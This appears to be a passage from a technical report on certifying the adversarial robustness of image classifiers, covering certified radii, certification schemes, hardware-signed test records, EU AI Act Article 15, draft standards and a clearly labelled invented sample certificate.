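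Patches and small shifts can change an image by far more than any radius that current methods certify. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph. If it changes each colour value by 0.5, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 43, while the largest certified radii on ImageNet are around 3. Shifting a sharp black-and-white vertical edge sideways by one pixel produces a change of length about 26. An attacker who wants to get any forbidden picture past a filter doesn't need to alter a particular original. They can try unrelated pictures until the filter misses one, and a certificate for another image does not prevent this.

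A patch or rotation that falls outside the certified radius doesn't make a certificate false, though rounding errors and software bugs can. The critics' objections are about how useful certificates are, and they matter more in some applications than in others.

Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. This is true when the attacker can edit the digital file, because any realistic set of attacks then includes small changes to every pixel. It isn't necessarily true for a street camera when the attacker can only put stickers on signs. That attacker can't make those small changes, so a classifier could resist every sticker and still fail an ℓp test.

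Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally define which images look the same to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. This is a good argument against demanding one certificate for every harmless change, but a weaker one against certificates for particular changes, such as rotations within a range of angles, because those are easy to define. Mangal and colleagues cite work that limits the angle instead of the pixel values and then applies ℓp methods to it. This seems to be their best reply, because it makes ℓp research useful even where ℓp budgets are the wrong ones.

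The case for proofs over attack tests is strong as long as the attacker stays within the budget, because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a proof's guarantee assumes that no allowed change alters the true label. This assumption is plausible for very small budgets but doubtful at 8/255, as the invalid images in Bartoldson's study suggest.

A deployed system can also run the certifier on every picture it receives and refuse to answer when the check fails. An attacker within the budget can cause refusals but can't change the label. The certifier must be fast, which is one reason Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz methods. They also argue that, in theory, a network can be accurate, robust and easy to certify if images of different classes are far enough apart.

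Later results partly support this optimism. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a small ℓ2 radius was high on CIFAR-10 but below 50% on ImageNet, so what is possible in theory has not been fully achieved in practice.

Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that few practitioners used certified defences, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still described most certification software as far from ready for deployment. They add that a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the data. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 2 around an image might include all the other images in a collection or none of them.

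Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They are more concerned that users will drop other protections because of the word "guarantee", a misuse they call security theatre. They accept that a limited certificate can still improve security, but think this misuse is likely.

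A certificate for small pixel changes is most useful to a service that receives image files from people who may have edited them slightly. For a classifier that reads road signs through a camera, a proof covering patches of a stated size would be more useful than a certificate with a larger ℓ2 radius.

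## Issuing a robustness certificate: schemes, signed test records and standards

Before buying a classifier, a service that accepts uploaded photographs may want an independent body to certify how well it resists small changes to images. The issuer has to decide for itself which property to certify and how to test it. The EU's AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy, and the draft international standard for statistical tests lets the organisation running them set the pass mark. Secure hardware can sign the results to prove that the test took place, but the signature doesn't prove that the attacks were strong.

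### Property, target and evidence

Authorities have certified software on the basis of tests since the 1980s. Traditional schemes define a property, a target and the evidence that the target has the property. For a cloud application, the property might be confidentiality and the evidence a set of test results. This works when the target is a list of components with known, fixed behaviour. A neural network's behaviour depends on its training, so Anisetti and colleagues propose three certification models: one for the training data, one for the training process and one for the trained model. Each has its own property, target and evidence procedure. They compare checking the training data to checking the skills and experience of a program's developer, which is not part of traditional schemes.

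### Why the property must name the attack

In a traditional scheme, the authority can define confidentiality before choosing the tests. Anisetti and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for robustness, because the definition has to include how the laboratory creates the altered samples.

If a certificate required "at least 80% accuracy under attack at 8/255" without naming the attack, a laboratory using FGSM could pass a network that had collapsed during FGSM training, a laboratory using PGD could fail the same network, and both would have followed the rules.

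A property that names PGD as the attack also needs to specify the loss, step size, number of steps and number of starts. With a pass mark of 90%, for example, whether Mądry's digit network passed would depend on the number of steps and starts. Alternatively, the property can require the correct label under every change within the budget, which only a proof can establish.

When a test uses a fixed attack, developers can train their model to resist that attack and little else. The authority can reduce this risk by treating the named attacks as a minimum and requiring the laboratory to add others designed for the model.

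### A refused certificate

In Anisetti and colleagues' example, a malware detector looks for suspicious patterns in a computer's performance measurements. An attacker tries to hide malware by altering those measurements.

| Part examined | Required property | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No samples planted to mislead the detector | A filter for planted samples found none | pass |
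| Training process | Use of randomized smoothing and adversarial training | Training code and saved checkpoints showed neither | fail |
| Trained model | Recall above 0.95 on altered malware | Recall was 0 | fail |

Recall is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags. With a recall of 0, the authority has to refuse to certify the model. The article doesn't name the attack or give the number of samples, so it doesn't fully follow its own rule about defining the property. These omissions would matter a great deal for a pass, but they hardly matter for a refusal, because each missed sample is a real error whatever method produced it.

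The requirement for the training process is a poor substitute for a test, because a developer can meet it by using a technique that didn't work. Even a network that collapsed during FGSM training would satisfy the adversarial-training part. Anisetti and colleagues plausibly attribute the detector's failure to the missing techniques, but they didn't retrain the detector with those techniques to test this.

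Their scheme also lets the authority certify each part separately. Because all three properties share the name "robustness against inference-time attacks", the training data could receive a certificate under that name even though the detector catches no altered malware. A buyer could easily misunderstand that certificate. It would be safer to issue nothing under that name unless the trained model passes.

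The pass mark also needs to allow for sampling error. A detector that caught 951 of 1,000 independent samples would meet the rule, but this would show only that its recall is at least about 93.8%, with 95% confidence. It would have to catch 962 to show with the same confidence that its recall exceeds 95%. An authority could build this allowance into the property by requiring (α, ζ)-safety under the named attack.

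### Signing the test record

A buyer may not trust the supplier's figures, and the supplier may not want to hand over the weights. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, address both problems by running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner and operating system can't tamper with. Their system relies on hashes, short codes computed from files. Changing a file in any way changes its hash. A signed robustness record takes five steps:

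1. The processor computes a hash of the test program as it loads.
2. The program creates attacked versions of the test images within a budget ε and computes their hash.
3. It runs the model on the attacked images and calculates the share that the model labels correctly.
4. The processor signs the model's hash, the images' hash and the score, together with the hash of the program.
5. The buyer checks the signature against the processor manufacturer's certificate and looks up the program's hash in a list of approved test programs.

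The supplier can't report a better score than the program calculated, or attach the score to a different model, without invalidating the signature. The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and whoever vouches for the test images and the program.

Duddu and colleagues measured how much time hashing and signing add to several kinds of computation on an Intel processor:

| Signed computation | Extra time |
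|---|---|
| Training a model | at most 0.32% |
| Measuring accuracy on a test set | at most 0.35% |
| One prediction, signed by the hardware | 39% to 3,955% |
| One prediction, signed with a software key that the hardware has vouched for | 17% to 117% |

The last row comes from their timings. Their table gives these overheads as 0.17% to 1.17%, apparently because it lists ratios as percentages. The overhead is high for single predictions because a prediction can take less than a millisecond, while a hardware signature takes about 30 milliseconds. Signing predictions is still useful because it lets a customer check that the certified model produced a particular answer. Without this check, a supplier could get a certificate for one model and deploy another.

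Duddu and colleagues didn't time the robustness record separately. Signing it should add little time, since the final step is an ordinary accuracy measurement, but running the attack inside the protected area could take very long. Training their largest face classifier, which has 14.7 million weights, took 643 minutes for ten passes through 11,852 pictures. A PGD step takes about as much computation as a training step, so 20 steps on that many pictures would take roughly 21 hours, and 100 steps with 20 starts would take about three months. Graphics processors with a protected mode would shorten this, and Duddu and colleagues planned to support them. Until then, suppliers have a reason to choose weak attacks to save computing time.

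### What a signature can't prove

Duddu and colleagues write that attestation, their term for this kind of signing, "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". The hardware would therefore also have signed the results of Sabre's faulty test code.

The signed fields don't include the attack's name, steps or starts. A buyer can't work these out from the program's hash without access to the program, so the issuer should add them to the record. The printed specification also omits the model from the inputs to the step that creates the attacked images. Images built to fool a different network would make a much weaker test, so whoever approves the program has to check that this step uses the model being tested.

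Signatures don't prevent selective reporting either, because someone can collect many signed records and report only the best one, which is still genuine. The issuer can prevent this by sampling the test images itself and recording every run.

Keeping the weights secret also makes outside scrutiny harder. Outsiders exposed most of the failed defences by attacking the models themselves, which someone with only a signed score can't do. An issuer could require the supplier to give later examiners access to the model, even if buyers never see it. Finally, anyone who extracted the processor's signing key could forge records. Duddu and colleagues leave that problem to the hardware manufacturers.

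### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, which include certain listed uses and AI built into regulated products. An ordinary photo-sorting service is unlikely to count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the duty as an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks that include adversarial examples. The article does not specify a required accuracy, perturbation budget or attack method.

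The second paragraph of Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis as a basis for such methods.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

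- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, and the others were still in development.

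### The European cybersecurity draft

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is the closest standard to this subject. It is meant to support the part of Article 15 that mentions adversarial examples. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft in May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July.

CEN-CENELEC states that the measures don't guarantee protection against every possible attack. If a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft's clauses on choosing relevant attacks, what the attacker knows and acceptance criteria are available only in the paid text. The free part, which covers the scope and definitions, doesn't mention FGSM or PGD and sets no numerical threshold.

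Providers who want advice sooner can use the non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025). It suggests testing with open-source attack toolkits, and in its worked example, a separate team repeats automated attacks after every change to the model. But it also recommends randomizing inputs as a defence against adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke a defence of this kind, so a provider who follows this advice still needs to test the model with an attack designed for the randomness.

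*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a 2024 technical report from the European standards body ETSI, gives a more specific list of attacks, which includes the Carlini and Wagner attack, FAB and Square.

### The international standards

ISO/IEC published standard 24029-2, on using formal methods to assess neural networks, in August 2023. Its introduction distinguishes between demonstrating robustness, for which statistics can be enough, and proving it, which takes formal analysis. A stability criterion must define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property expected of them. For a classifier, the criterion applies to every input in the defined set, not only test examples.

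That set can be very small. In one example from the standard, a picture of a car must keep its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. ISO/IEC warns that such a guarantee doesn't extend to other pictures, so a claim about a population of pictures requires proofs on a random sample. The rules on stability set no minimum radius or share of proved images.

Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated it for comment in December 2025 and by June 2026 listed the vote as closed. The draft says both FGSM and PGD "can be used" to create adversarial changes, without recommending either. It measures adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change, but doesn't require a particular number of steps or starts. A tester could therefore follow this passage with a single FGSM step, and a collapsed network would score very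 well on that test.

The draft contains no numerical threshold for passing. The organisation must set and justify one before the assessment, based on the task and the context. If it didn't set one when planning the system, it may do so during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance. That is sensible engineering, but for a certificate it would be better if someone other than the developer chose the threshold.

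One of the draft's methods compares performance with and without the disturbance, and the system "shall be considered robust" if the drop is below the threshold. Like PROSAC's limit on adversarial risk, this can favour a less accurate model, because it has fewer correct answers to lose. An attack test is also not enough evidence to call a system robust. According to the draft's own discussion of methods that estimate failure probabilities, statistical approaches are not sound.

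The draft gives more useful guidance on when to repeat a test. It recommends reassessing a network that moves to different hardware or a different number format. The assessment must consider any changes in the order of calculations. The draft also requires regular tests on new data from actual use, at intervals that depend on the risk.

| Text | Status | Numerical threshold | FGSM or PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
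| Article 15, AI Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | Neither |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Draft | None in the free part | Neither in the free part |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | None in its rules on stability | Neither in those rules |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | None; the organisation sets its own | Both, as options |

### A sample certificate

The certificate below is invented, including the laboratory, the model and every result. It covers a small network trained to make its robustness easier to prove, so that the certificate can report both an attack result and a certified accuracy.

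| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Status** | **INVENTED EXAMPLE, NOT A REAL CERTIFICATE** |
| Issuer | Example Laboratory, certificate 2026-014 |
| Model | Upload classifier 3.2, ten classes; SHA-256 hash of weights 7c1e…90ab |
| Preprocessing | Averages the upload down to 32 by 32 pixels, scales values to 0–1; hash of code 41d7…e2f8 |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit; processor and software versions in the annex |
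| Test images | 2,000, drawn at random by the laboratory from uploads of September and October 2026; none used in development |
| Budget | ℓ∞ norm, ε = 2/255, applied to the 32 by 32 image; white-box attacker |
| Requirement | Certified accuracy of at least 60% at the lower end of its 95% interval; fixed on 2 November 2026, before testing |
| Attack 1 | AutoAttack, standard version, code version a91c…: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps, one start; Auto-PGD with DLR loss and FAB, each 100 steps for each of nine target classes, one start; Square, 5,000 tries |
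| Attack 2 | PGD with margin loss, laboratory code 1.4: 100 steps of 0.25/255, 20 random starts |
| Checks on the attacks | Accuracy reached 0% at ε = 32/255; Square broke no image that the gradient attacks had missed; two days of attacks designed for this model found no further errors |
| Clean accuracy | 1,584 images, 79.2% (95% interval 77.4% to 81.0%) |
| Accuracy under all attacks | 1,372 images, 68.6% (66.6% to 70.6%) |
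| Certified accuracy | 1,296 images, 64.8% (62.7% to 66.9%); α,β-CROWN, code version 5e20…, limit of 1,000 seconds per image |
| Result | Requirement met |
| Exclusions | Larger changes, patches, rotations, poisoned training data, pictures outside the ten classes, and the effect of rounding on the proofs |
| Dates | Tested 9–20 November 2026; issued 1 December 2026; expires 30 November 2027 |
| Void if | The weights, preprocessing, arithmetic or source of uploads change; someone confirms an error within the budget on an image counted as proved; a bug in the verifier affects these proofs |

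The preprocessing matters because an attacker edits the upload, not the small image that the network receives. Averaging neighbouring pixels can't enlarge a change of 2/255 per value, so the certificate also covers changes of that size to the upload. A resizing method that sharpens the picture could enlarge them, and the certificate would then no longer cover them.

The lower end of the interval for certified accuracy is 62.7%, and the upper end of the interval for accuracy under attack is 70.6%. Each limit has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, so the laboratory can state with about 95% confidence that true robust accuracy for the whole population of uploads lies between them, leaving aside the effect of rounding.

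A better attack wouldn't necessarily void this certificate. Unless a proof is wrong, it could break only the 76 images that have neither a proof nor a known error. The attack score would then need revising, to 64.8% at worst, but the requirement concerns certified accuracy and would still be met. For a network too large for useful proofs, the laboratory would enter "none" for certified accuracy. With the same attack results, the network's robust accuracy could then be anywhere from 0% to 70.6%, and the laboratory would have to refuse a certificate with this requirement.

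### Wording for buyers

Most buyers will read a one-sentence summary, where it is easy to claim too much. These are some claims that the sample results do and don't support:

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| "68.6% of the test images kept the correct label under the listed attacks at ℓ∞ 2/255." | "The model blocks 68.6% of attacks." |
| "Apart from rounding, the laboratory proved that 64.8% of the test images keep the correct label under every change within the budget." | "The model is proven secure." |
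| "For 76 images, the laboratory found neither an error nor a proof." | "Those 76 images are robust." |
| "The model met a requirement fixed before the test." | "The model complies with Article 15 of the AI Act." |

If secure hardware had signed the record, the issuer could add that the listed program produced these scores for the model with this hash, but couldn't call the model "hardware-verified robust".

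This test wouldn't support the claim about the AI Act even if the model had passed on every image, because Article 15 also covers poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality, which the test excludes or doesn't examine. The supplier also couldn't rely on a presumption of compliance, since the European cybersecurity standard is still a draft.
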